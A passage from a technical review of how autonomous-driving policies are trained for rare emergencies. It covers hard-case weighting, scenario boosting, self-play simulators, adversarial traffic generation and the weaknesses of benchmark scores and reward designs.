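| Moments of disagreement | 5.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% |
| Scenes with disagreement | 8.5% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| Moments with rare actions | 6.5% | 16.5% | 79.5% |
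| Scenes with rare actions | 9.0% | 17.0% | 78.5% |

All six weightings reduced collisions, and weighting moments always worked better than weighting whole scenes. The weighted policies seem to have used some imitation too, so 14.0 per cent is probably the fairer baseline. The best policy still collided in one in 18 scenes.

The exact numbers may not be reliable. The main text gives a million training steps and a CQL penalty strength of 5, but the appendix gives 510,000 steps and a strength of 2. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which would be unlikely with 1,000 test scenes, so the results may be rounded or come from fewer scenes. The one-point gap between disagreement and rare actions could easily be due to chance.

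The study is also a weak test of hand-written rules. Distance from the lane centre makes up 47 per cent of the rule-based score, and being on a collision course only 5 per cent. The collision-course formula also multiplies distance by closing speed, whereas time to collision is distance divided by closing speed. With the car at 13.9 m/s, a pedestrian 20 m ahead therefore gets the maximum score of 1, but a pedestrian 5 m ahead gets only 0.35.

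### Too much weight on hard cases

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found smaller gains in a larger Waymo study, *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, which used over 14,000 hours of driving. They trained a network to predict whether planners under development would collide or nearly collide when driving a recorded ten-second segment in simulation. They then used the network's scores to choose training data for a different planner, which learned by imitation.

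A planner trained on a random tenth of the data had a collision rate of 1.50 per cent, about the same as one trained on all of it (1.46 per cent). Training on the hardest tenth gave 1.23 per cent, and training on the easiest tenth gave 4.15 per cent. But the planner trained on the hardest tenth made less progress along its route and performed the same or worse in easy scenes. A schedule that began with even sampling and gradually favoured harder segments had the lowest overall failure rate, with a collision rate of 1.25 per cent. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Waymo researchers, also found that imitation got worse when trained only on the hardest 1 per cent.

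*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) also recommends keeping some easier scenes so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle them. It argues that difficulty depends on the policy, so developers need to update the scores as training proceeds. Bronstein and colleagues' results suggest that some of the difficulty comes from the scene itself, because scores based on other planners' failures also predicted where the new planner would struggle.

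### Training on the worst class of scenario

The methods so far score moments or clips one at a time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, propose *scenario boosting*, which concentrates on whole classes of scenario:

$$\min_\theta\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a class that people can name, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road. $G(s)$ supplies varied examples of it, each with an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. The network $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures its error. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error on whichever class currently has the highest average error.

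Suppose the motorcyclist appears in one example in a million and the network always fails on it, with an error of 1, while its average error elsewhere is 0.001. Fixing the failure would reduce the overall average error by only about 0.1 per cent, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Under scenario boosting, this class has by far the highest error, so training focuses entirely on it.

Taking the maximum over single examples would be simpler, but one wrong label could then dominate training. For example, in a class of 200 clips, the network's error might be 0.02 on every clip except one, where a wrong label makes it 1. The maximum is then 1, but the average is only about 0.025. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, did take the maximum over single examples, and in a face-detection test their method reached a lower error than ordinary training, with far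 fewer passes through the data. However, they had first removed every image that a trained network got wrong, which also removes most wrong labels, so their data were cleaner than real driving data.

Another difficulty is that a class may consist of collisions no policy can avoid, such as when a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. That class's error would stay the highest, so training would keep focusing on it to no benefit. Comparing each class's error with the lowest achievable error would avoid this. The objective also doesn't account for how often a class occurs, and it reflects severity only if the error measure does.

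### How Meteor finds a class of failure

Mobileye uses an AI agent called Meteor to search millions of hours of recorded driving for the classes. Each clip has a written description, scores for properties such as visibility and rarity, and an *embedding*, a list of numbers used to find similar clips.

Meteor starts from a failure of the current network on its training data and suggests a cause. In the published example, the network seems to rely on seeing a head, a torso and legs, and to give too little weight to people who are partly hidden. Meteor then writes searches such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood", ranks the results and picks the most informative clips. If the network's error on these clips is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds clips of that kind to the training data. When there are too few recordings, it can use generated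 ones. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) explains that Meteor does not look for "black swans", combinations of rare conditions that are unlikely to recur.

The check for repeated failure is useful, but it doesn't establish the cause. Partly hidden people are harder for any network to detect, so we should expect an above-average error whether or not missing legs are the problem. A better comparison would use people who are just as small and dark in the image but have visible legs. Meteor should also choose the test clips without knowing how the network did on them, or the check will tend to confirm the explanation.

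The searches can also go wrong. Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, found that language models writing code to describe driving scenes often reversed relationships, for example confusing bicycles in front of a car with a car in front of bicycles. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, describe a system that came first in one ranking of a contest based on the same data. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of matching moments found and the share of other moments rejected, was 77 per cent, where guessing gives 50. If both shares were 77 per cent and one moment in 10,000 matched, the search would return about 3,000 wrong moments for every right one. Meteor may do better, but Mobileye gives no accuracy figure for its searches.

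Neither Mobileye post includes failure rates before and after training with Meteor, or the number of Meteor's explanations that were correct. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the Korean university KAIST used a similar process, adding 1,400 clips chosen partly for their similarity to the network's failures. They didn't measure the effect of those clips separately from their other changes. The support for scenario boosting is therefore mostly reasoning and some examples of what Meteor finds.

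Meteor's published example is also about detection, where a person can look at the clip and supply the right answer. But a hundred more clips of drivers braking won't show whether swerving would have been better.

### Memorised clips, wrong labels and distorted odds

A network that trains on the same few clips hundreds of times may memorise them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested an objective much like scenario boosting, but with a fixed list of groups. One task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 photographs. The network classified every training photograph correctly, but only 41.1 per cent of new photographs in its worst group, the same as with ordinary training. Stopping training early raised this to 88.3 per cent. A developer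 should therefore compare errors on a class's training clips with errors on clips kept out of training, preferably from other places and days.

Weighting also amplifies wrong labels. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that large networks can fit even random labels. If one clip in every 10,000 is critical and another has a wrong label, sampling both 1,000 times as often raises the share of wrong labels in training from 0.01 to about 8 per cent. Errors in the data can also cause a high score. Guillen-Perez's rules include how suddenly acceleration changes, calculated from speeds recorded 0.1 seconds apart, so an error of just 0.04 m/s in one recorded speed can produce the maximum score for sudden movement.

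Finally, giving dangerous clips more weight can make a policy overestimate how common danger is. Suppose a car waiting in a side street pulls out once in 1,000 encounters, causing a crash scored at −100 if the policy has kept its speed. Slowing down scores −1 every time, while keeping speed averages −0.1, so keeping speed is the better choice. If training samples the clips of the car pulling out 100 times as often as the others, they make up about 9.1 per cent of encounters. Keeping speed then appears to average −9.1, so the policy slows down every time.

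One correction is to multiply each example's error by its share of the original data divided by its share of the training data. Bronstein and colleagues tried this, including weaker versions. The full correction can make training less noisy, but it also restores the original objective, in which rare cases count for very little. Another is to give extra weight to every encounter with a waiting car, whether or not it pulls out. This gives the policy more practice with the situation without changing the proportion of waiting cars that pull out.

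### Can anyone list the whole tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the tail as huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". This is plausible if it is enough to list broad classes of cases, since a network that has learned to detect partly hidden people may also detect them in many situations nobody listed.

The number of classes a list needs depends on how heavy the tail is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe this with the exponent $\beta$, where a lower value means a heavier tail. If the number of classes is unlimited, covering 99 per cent of the tail takes about 60 classes at $\beta=2$, about 5,900 at $\beta=1.5$ and about 57 million at $\beta=1.25$. Their argument about slow learning uses $\beta=1.25$, and at that value listing the tail looks hopeless unless training on one class also fixes many others.

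Broader classes shorten the list but can hide failures. Lim and colleagues sorted clips into 240 combinations of the car's movement and the road users nearby, and found that a construction detour, an unloading school bus and an ambulance ahead could all fall into the same combination. Averaging over a class can also hide failures. If a class contains 1,000 partly hidden people and the network misses all ten children behind vans but nobody else, its failure rate for the class is 1 per cent. Xu and colleagues, who built the WOD-E2E dataset, needed a category called "Others" for scenes that fitted none of their named groups.

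Some failures may also be hard to put into words. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that their agent can name. A network might fail reliably at a certain combination of sun angle, road curve and pedestrian speed without any human or AI recognising the pattern. Searching by embedding can help because it finds similar clips without a description. But Meteor starts from failures in the training data, so it has no starting point for a kind of emergency that nobody has recorded.

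A developer can estimate how much a list is missing by applying the Good-Turing method to failures found in new driving.

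## Practising in simulated traffic

A simulator can show what would have happened if a driver had swerved instead of braking, at least in its own version of traffic. Recordings can't show this, even if training gives the hardest ones more weight. A policy that overestimates the value of swerving into oncoming traffic can try it in simulation, crash, and learn to avoid it.

### Practice against replayed traffic

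The simplest simulated traffic is a recording. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, the 2022 Waymo study, a policy called BC-SAC drove one car through ten-second scenes from San Francisco while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]+\lambda\log\pi(a_{\text{driver}}\mid s)$$

The first part is the value estimate. The second part is higher when the policy is more likely to choose the recorded driver's action, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. TD3+BC uses a similar mixture, but BC-SAC can correct its value estimates using its own simulated drives.

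The reward covers only the car's distance to the nearest vehicle and to the road edge. Each has a one-metre margin to encourage the car to keep clear. In a smaller experiment, this worked better than a simple yes-or-no reward.

The table compares four methods, all trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is measured against the recorded driver. Closed-loop imitation trains the policy to make its own simulated drives resemble human ones.

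| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC had 55 per cent fewer failures than plain imitation and 38 per cent fewer than closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes, it did no better than closed-loop imitation. Some of the gain may come from caution alone, because BC-SAC also covered less of the route, and a car that travels less far has fewer chances to hit anything. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe.

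Training only on the hardest 1 per cent of scenes raised plain imitation's failure rate in those scenes from 5.79 to 7.66 per cent. BC-SAC's rose less, from 2.59 to 3.61 per cent, but its route progress fell to 75 per cent.

Replayed traffic is flawed because it can't react to the policy's car. If the policy slows down earlier than the recorded driver did, a replayed car behind it keeps coming and hits it, and the policy is penalised for being careful. The Waymo researchers sorted 40 failures of each of two policies by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's, another road user ran into the policy's car because the policy had departed from the recording. Replay can also reward carelessness, because a driver who braked for the recorded car brakes in every trial, and the policy can learn to rely on that.

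### How self-play works

In self-play, the policy learns by driving among simulated road users that it also controls, rather than from a recording. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, an Apple system that learned to drive this way without any human driving data.

The simulator creates each world by randomly stretching, skewing or mirroring one of eight synthetic maps. It places up to 150 road users at random and gives each a destination. A single network with six million weights controls all of them, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and learns from all their experience.

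The simulator varies the weight each road user gives to rules such as stopping at red lights and staying in lane, because the policy would learn little about surprises if everyone drove identically. Some road users drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against the traffic. Each has access to its own settings but not anyone else's, so it has to allow for unpredictable behaviour.

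GIGAFLOW trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference is the *advantage*. In its simplest form,

$$A=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network expects from situation $s$ onwards. PPO judges actions that the policy has actually tried. It doesn't search all possible actions for the highest estimate, as many offline methods do.

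On an empty road, $V$ is about the same before and after each step, so the advantage is close to zero. If the car brakes late for a pedestrian and $V$ drops from −10 to −60, the advantage is 0.99 × (−60) + 10 = −49.4. GIGAFLOW discards up to 80 per cent of its steps, those with advantages closest to zero. This avoids the curse of rarity by concentrating training on critical moments, without anyone having to label them. Weighting recordings has a similar effect, but the simulator keeps producing new cases.

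In a full training run, the simulated road users cover 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). At the stated cost of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000. Over the same distance on real roads, about 1 billion miles, a type of scenario that occurs once in 10 million miles would come up about 100 times.

Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Cars in the far lane still couldn't merge reliably after 3 million km of training, but after 90 million km every car got through.

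### Three million kilometres between incidents

GIGAFLOW's trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. This implies an average speed of about 20 km/h, so most of the driving was slow and urban. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco when crashes of any kind are counted.

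The simulated figure shows that road users all running the same careful policy can share a road for a very long time without hitting one another, but it is not a safety estimate for real roads. For this test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances in how the cars moved, let the policy act more often, and set every road user to put safety first.

The tests on outside benchmarks are more informative because other software controlled the traffic. In 1,118 nuPlan scenes, the policy had 15 collisions. The researchers reviewed each one and judged nine to be unavoidable, for example because another road user appeared inside the car's own outline. In four others, a pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. The remaining two happened because someone else ran a red light. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo recordings, they judged only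 five of 187 collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

Their explanation is less convincing for CARLA, where pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road without reacting to the car caused 20 per cent of the policy's infractions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues count these as a limitation of the benchmark and say that avoiding them would require drastic overfitting. But such emergencies also happen on real roads, and a car that approached more slowly would avoid some of these collisions, just as the car passing the van at 40 km/h stops in time.

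### Adding crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers

GIGAFLOW's roads contain other road users and stationary obstacles, but no construction zones or crash sites. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, a July paper from the company Applied Intuition, add them. Their simulator takes its road layouts from real maps and fills them with a different random mixture each time:

- cars, buses and lorries parked along the kerb
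- groups of crashed vehicles, such as a rear-end pile-up or a side-on collision
- lanes closed by traffic cones, sometimes with workers standing nearby
- pedestrians who use crossings, alone or in groups, and others who walk across the road between them
- cars that follow hand-written rules and may switch between normal, assertive and cautious driving.

In self-play, copies of one policy can settle into habits that work only among themselves. The scripted road users also disrupt these habits, because they follow different rules. TerraZero also varies each vehicle's size, how it responds to its controls, and the timing of traffic lights.

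The trained policy is small, with about 3.5 million weights. It learned without any human driving data and has no rule-based planner as a fallback. On InterPlan, it scored 70.87 out of 100 in the 80 official scenes, where the best earlier planner scored 63.66. It scored 71.31 in a larger set of 335 scenes.

The policy lost the most points for lack of progress. In the 335 scenes, it scored 67.1 for progress along the route and 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault. The second score means it still caused a collision in roughly one scene in 20.

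### DriveZero and OpenGigaflow

Xiaomi's researchers reached similar scores by a different method. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) describes DriveRL, a policy that normally trains as the only learner in its simulation. Each simulation starts from one of 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. In half of the simulations, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and in the rest they use a simple car-following formula that makes them brake for whatever is ahead. Occasionally, the simulator deliberately creates an emergency by making the car in front brake hard without warning.

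DriveRL's simulator also reduces one problem with replayed traffic. Some cars appear only partway through a recording, and by then the policy may be somewhere the recorded driver never was, so a new car could appear right in front of it. The simulator adds a late arrival only if the policy's car is within 5 m of its recorded position and the new car wouldn't hit anyone.

He and colleagues also trained versions with self-play, in which the policy controlled up to ten other vehicles. The best self-play version averaged 93.11 across six nuPlan tests and the others scored between 92.2 and 92.4, compared with 93.01 for DriveRL. On these tests, the choice of practice partners seems to matter less than practising at all. The researchers suspect that nuPlan can't reveal the benefit of self-play because the cars it simulates drive by the car-following formula. They chose the self-play version for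 their real cars.

In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source system that trains only on CARLA's synthetic maps. They say it matches the benchmark results of GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero, and reproduces GIGAFLOW's training on one GPU instead of eight. Other groups can therefore check these results and run experiments that the original developers did not.

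### Learned policies now lead on nuPlan and InterPlan

The table shows scores on val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes of 14 common types, run with cars that react to the policy. It also shows scores on InterPlan's 80 official scenes. All the figures come from Wu and colleagues except DriveRL's, which come from He and colleagues.

| Planner | How it works | val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.13 | 42 |
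| SPDM, 15 candidate paths | Rules | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | Rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.73 | 25.8 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive with PDM scoring | Imitation and rules | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 90.60 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | Self-play with scripted road users | 94.19 | 70.87 |
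| DriveRL | Practice against replayed and rule-based traffic | 94.25 | – |

PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that once led on nuPlan, is now about two points behind on val14 and far behind on InterPlan. SPDM, a variant that considers more possible paths, gained almost 22 points on InterPlan when the number of candidates increased from 15 to 60, but lost a little on val14. TerraZero did better than either version on both tests with a single set of weights.

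The order of the top three on val14 means little. One completely failed scene out of 1,118 changes the score by 0.09 points, which is more than the gap between TerraZero and DriveRL. Different research groups also get different scores for the same planner. CaRL, a 2025 policy trained with simple rewards, scores 90.60 in Wu and colleagues' table and 93.12 in He and colleagues'.

The gap between practice and offline learning is much larger. On what appears to be the same set of hard nuPlan scenes, DriveRL scored 89.18 and ICDP, the offline method that penalises interaction distribution shift, scored 72.9. Part of DriveRL's lead may come from training with the same kind of car-following formula that nuPlan uses for its traffic. But GIGAFLOW had never trained with such cars or on nuPlan's maps, yet it scored 93.8 on val14.

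These results suggest that driving policies can learn to handle rare situations with the right training method. Construction zones and jaywalkers are scarce in recordings, but a policy that met them often in simulation handled them better than any earlier planner. Simulated practice doesn't always work this well, since an earlier policy trained with PPO scored only 42.1 on InterPlan. Wu and colleagues credit their scripted road users for TerraZero's higher score, but don't report the same policy's performance without them.

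It is less clear how well practice prepares a policy for kinds of emergency absent from its training. InterPlan doesn't test this for TerraZero because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the benchmark's scenes resemble those the policy practised. GIGAFLOW's results in CARLA come closer to such a test. The CARLA benchmark stages situations based on a US government list of common events before crashes, and GIGAFLOW beat the previous best policy without training on any scripted scene. However, dense self-play traffic probably produced many similar situations by chance, so a proper test would still need to leave a kind of emergency out of training.

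### What the scores and rewards leave out

nuPlan scores do not include a penalty for running red lights. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues added one during training. Violations fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all six nuPlan scores fell too, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. A developer who chose the policy with the higher score would therefore choose the one that ran more red lights. DriveRL, the policy in the table, was trained without this penalty.

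Designers must also decide how bad each outcome is in simulation. DriveRL's reward deducts 1 point for a collision and a base of 2 points, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road. Either event ends the trial. At these base values, if the only way to avoid a pedestrian is to drive onto an empty verge, the policy gets a higher reward for hitting the pedestrian, and more practice would make it more certain to do so.

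### Perfect positions instead of camera images

In training, GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveRL receive a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds instead of processing camera images. This makes billions of simulated steps feasible, but it can also remove what makes an emergency difficult.

TerraZero's policy, for example, receives the true positions of up to 20 road users within 50 m. If these include a pedestrian hidden behind a van 50 m ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in time by braking at only 1.9 m/s², about a quarter of hard braking. The policy can brake only once a pedestrian is listed, so it doesn't need to learn to slow down for vans in general. To learn that habit, it needs a simulator that hides whatever the car's sensors couldn't detect. GIGAFLOW adds noise and withholds some information, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their work largely leaves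 perception out.

A policy that practised with positions can teach one that uses cameras. DriveZero, a camera-based policy from He and colleagues, learns to copy the paths that DriveRL would take in recorded scenes. On NAVSIM, a benchmark based on nuPlan recordings, a small version of the network scored 93.92 when it copied human drivers and 93.61 when it copied DriveRL. The latter score rose to 94.41 when the network also copied DriveRL's paths along other routes through the same scenes, which recordings of human drivers can't provide.

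The full DriveZero policy, trained with extra simulated scenes, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. But according to KE:SAI, whose researchers helped create NAVSIM, the test follows each planned path for a few seconds without letting the policy replan. NAVSIM therefore doesn't test whether the policy recovers from its own mistakes.

In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, the camera-based policy that learned from DriveRL scored 81.9 in easy scenes, 60.5 in medium ones, 24.7 in hard ones and 27.6 in extreme ones. Its average of 46.6 is well above the previous best of 38.5, but its scores in hard and extreme scenes are low given how well DriveRL does on nuPlan. He and colleagues didn't test DriveRL itself in HUGSIM, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from using cameras and how much from the harder scenes.

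Other groups are working on the same step. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trains a camera-based policy with help from a teacher trained by self-play in TerraZero's simulator. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses self-play to train a policy that plans from images. In one illustrated example, the policy starts close to the road edge, slows down and steers back into its lane, while a version trained by imitation drifts off the road.

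He and colleagues also ran the self-play version of DriveRL on a few real cars, including on a crowded city street. They provide a video but no failure rate, so the trial shows that the policy can drive a real car but gives little evidence of how safely it drives.

### Short scenes

Each nuPlan scene lasts about 15 seconds and covers less than 100 m, so all 1,118 scenes in val14 add up to less than 112 km, or about 70 miles. Over that distance, a driver aged 35 to 54 would on average be at fault in 0.007 near-crashes. The val14 scenes are balanced by type rather than randomly sampled, but the types are common ones. A score of 94 on val14 is good evidence of competent everyday driving but almost no evidence of how a system would handle emergencies.

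Short scenes also cut off the consequences of a decision. If a policy swerves around a pedestrian and stops across the oncoming lane just before the scene ends, the test ends before an oncoming car could hit it. Training episodes can last much longer. In GIGAFLOW, road users make long trips across a map, and the policy learns to reroute around an obstruction 156 m away.

### Other road users who panic

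Even perfect camera images wouldn't make simulated people behave like real ones. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work but are "alien" and incompatible with people.

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow street. They pass safely if both steer to their own right or both steer to their own left. Copies of one policy can settle on steering left and then avoid each other every time. If one of them meets a human driver who steers right, both cars move to the same side of the street and collide. A reward for keeping to the correct lane discourages this habit, but a designer can't write a reward for every convention that drivers share.

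Panic is harder to reproduce. GIGAFLOW's varied settings create reckless drivers, but even these are skilled at maximising their reward. A frightened person may freeze in the middle of a junction, or swerve and then steer back too hard. No sensible reward makes such actions the best choice, so self-play is unlikely to produce them.

A Waymo benchmark measures how realistic simulated road users are by comparing them with eight seconds of recorded traffic. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 and TerraZero 0.63, while the recorded drivers scored 0.72. But the recordings are mostly of ordinary driving, so even a policy that matched them perfectly could behave differently from real people in an emergency.

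Cornelisse and colleagues correct the alien conventions by adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play, and the resulting policies coordinate well with recorded drivers they had not trained on. At 25 mph, half an hour of driving covers 12.5 miles, in which we would expect about 0.001 at-fault near-crashes. That can be enough driving to learn which side people usually pass on, but it almost certainly includes no examples of a driver panicking.

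## Generating emergencies and checking them against reality

Self-play produces emergencies only by chance, and hardly any in which a person panics. Developers can create emergencies deliberately by training or prompting simulated road users to cause trouble for the policy. They can also use a *world model*, a learned simulator that generates what the car would perceive after each action, to produce events that no fleet has recorded. In either case, the policy learns from simulated emergencies, so developers have to check them against real ones.

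### Training an attacker

In adversarial training, the policy competes with an attacker that controls other road users:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\pi_\theta,\psi)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ when the attacker behaves according to $\psi$. Training alternates between changing the attacker to lower $J$ and changing the policy to raise it. The set $\Psi$ limits the attacker to plausible behaviour. Without this limit, the attacker could ram the car at an impossible speed.

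*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a system called ADV-0, which starts from a model of normal traffic and makes harmful behaviour more common. Ideally, the attacker would choose a path $Y$ for another road user with probability

$$P_{\text{attack}}(Y)\propto P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where $J(Y)$ is the policy's reward when the other road user takes that path. Suppose a nearby car cuts in 1 per cent of the time in normal traffic, and this lowers the policy's reward by 10 points. At $\tau=10$ the attacker cuts in about 3 per cent of the time, at $\tau=2$ about 60 per cent, and at $\tau=1$ almost always.

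The attacker network proposes several paths and learns to favour those that reduce the policy's reward. Simulating the policy's response to every path would be slow, so ADV-0 estimates the reward by comparing each path with the policy's recent paths in the same scene. When checked against full simulation, this estimate ranked pairs of paths correctly 80 per cent of the time. The attacker learns to lower the total reward, not only to cause collisions, so it also makes the policy stall at a junction or leave its route.

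The researchers used six reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies on scenes from Waymo recordings, then tested the policies in simulation against recorded traffic and four kinds of attacker. CAT, an earlier method, chooses attacks by how likely they are to cause a collision.

| What the policy trained against | Crashes, average of five tests | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, average |
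|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 24.0% | 15.9% | 71.0% |
| CAT | 27.9% | 18.3% | 67.6% |
| Rule-of-thumb attacks | 28.7% | 20.1% | 65.0% |
| Recorded traffic only | 32.0% | 20.9% | 64.4% |

Policies trained against ADV-0 crashed a quarter less often than policies trained on recorded traffic. They also covered more of their routes, so the gain didn't come from caution. But they still crashed in about one in six scenes with recorded traffic, which is far too often for use on a real road.

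The researchers also tested the policies on rare, dangerous scenes from the recordings, with simulated traffic that reacted to the car. The ADV-0 policies had near misses in 63 per cent of these scenes, compared with 83 per cent for CAT policies and 90 per cent for policies trained on recorded traffic. Near misses don't include collisions, so a policy could lower this figure by crashing instead. But the ADV-0 policies also averaged a longer minimum time to collision, 0.99 s compared with 0.59 s for those trained on recorded traffic.

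The paper also proves a lower bound on the policy's reward in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}}\ge J_{\text{attack}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value, and $D$ measures how far the attacker departs from the model of normal traffic. With $\gamma=0.99$, the deduction is $140\,V_{\max}\sqrt D$, which exceeds $V_{\max}$ unless $D$ is below about 0.00005. An attacker that close to normal traffic would hardly attack. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the model, but a driver who panics may not.

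### Asking a vision-language model to cause trouble

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the attacker. The system picks the car nearest to the policy's car in the CARLA simulator and uses rules to assign it a dangerous manoeuvre. For example, a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and an oncoming car crosses the centre line or makes a U-turn. Gemini then edits the car's normal path to carry out the manoeuvre, and other software smooths the result into a path a real car could follow.

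On average across three towns, the VILTA policy crashed in 34 per cent of difficult drives, compared with 57 per cent for CAT and 48 per cent for VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model to supply rewards. In ordinary drives, the rates were 21 per cent for VILTA, 29 per cent for CAT and 25 per cent for VLM-RL.

The comparison favours VILTA because its policy had trained against the same attacker used in the hard drives. The samples also seem small, since all the crash rates are consistent with 30 drives per town, ten from each of three training runs. In one town, VILTA's crash rate was 13 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points. ADV-0's results are stronger evidence because they include attackers that its policies had not trained against.

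Attacks can also target one planner's weaknesses. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a lightweight copy of a planner to search for scenes in which the original would crash. For one planner, 60 per cent of the collisions the copy predicted also happened with the original, but the copy missed 43 per cent of the original's collisions. The targeted scenes led to a closed-loop score of 4.394, compared with 3.939 for scenes generated by rules.

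### Crashes that nobody could avoid

An attacker can win by creating unavoidable collisions, such as when a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car reaches the pedestrian before it starts to slow, so the policy earns the same reward whether or not it brakes, and it learns nothing about braking.

The policy may instead learn to drive too cautiously. To stop within 5 m with a delay of 0.5 s, the car would have to pass the van at no more than 21 km/h. If the attacker sends a pedestrian out from behind every van, the policy will slow to that speed for every van. That speed may be appropriate near a school, but on most streets it would hold up traffic for a very rare danger.

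The penalty for a collision should increase with impact speed. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car can't stop in time, but braking reduces its speed at impact from 50 to 29 km/h. If every collision had the same penalty, braking in this case wouldn't improve the policy's score.

Both studies suggest that training against a harsher attacker doesn't always produce a better driving policy. In the ADV-0 experiments, the rule-of-thumb attacker made a trained policy crash in 70 per cent of scenes, compared with 41 per cent for ADV-0's attacker, yet training against the rule-of-thumb attacker gave worse results. ADV-0 also did worse when $\tau$ was so low that its attacker always chose the most harmful path. The best setting was $\tau=0.1$. At $\tau=5$, the attacks were too close to random variation to help much.

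Chen and colleagues found something similar when they varied how often VILTA generated hard scenarios. With one for every two normal scenarios, the policy crashed in 50 per cent of hard scenarios in its training town. With one for every eight, it crashed in 30 per cent and completed more of its route.

A developer can also check each generated crash by searching for a path the car could physically have taken to avoid it. The search should begin several seconds before the attack, or it will reject emergencies that the car could have prevented by approaching more slowly. It should also use only what the car's sensors could have detected.

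### Generating sensor data for events nobody recorded

Attackers such as those in ADV-0 and VILTA change how road users move, but a camera-based policy also needs images of the emergency. One way to make them is to reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D and render it from other positions, as KE:SAI does to test whether policies recover from deviations. According to Waymo (2026), which released its Waymo World Model in February, such reconstructions break down when the new route differs too much from the recorded one, because parts of the scene were never filmed.

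The Waymo World Model generates the missing parts. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Further training taught it to produce data for Waymo's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as camera images. Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- They can change the car's actions, for example to find out whether it could safely have kept going instead of yielding.
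- They can change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe a change in words, such as a different time of day, or ask for an entirely new scene.

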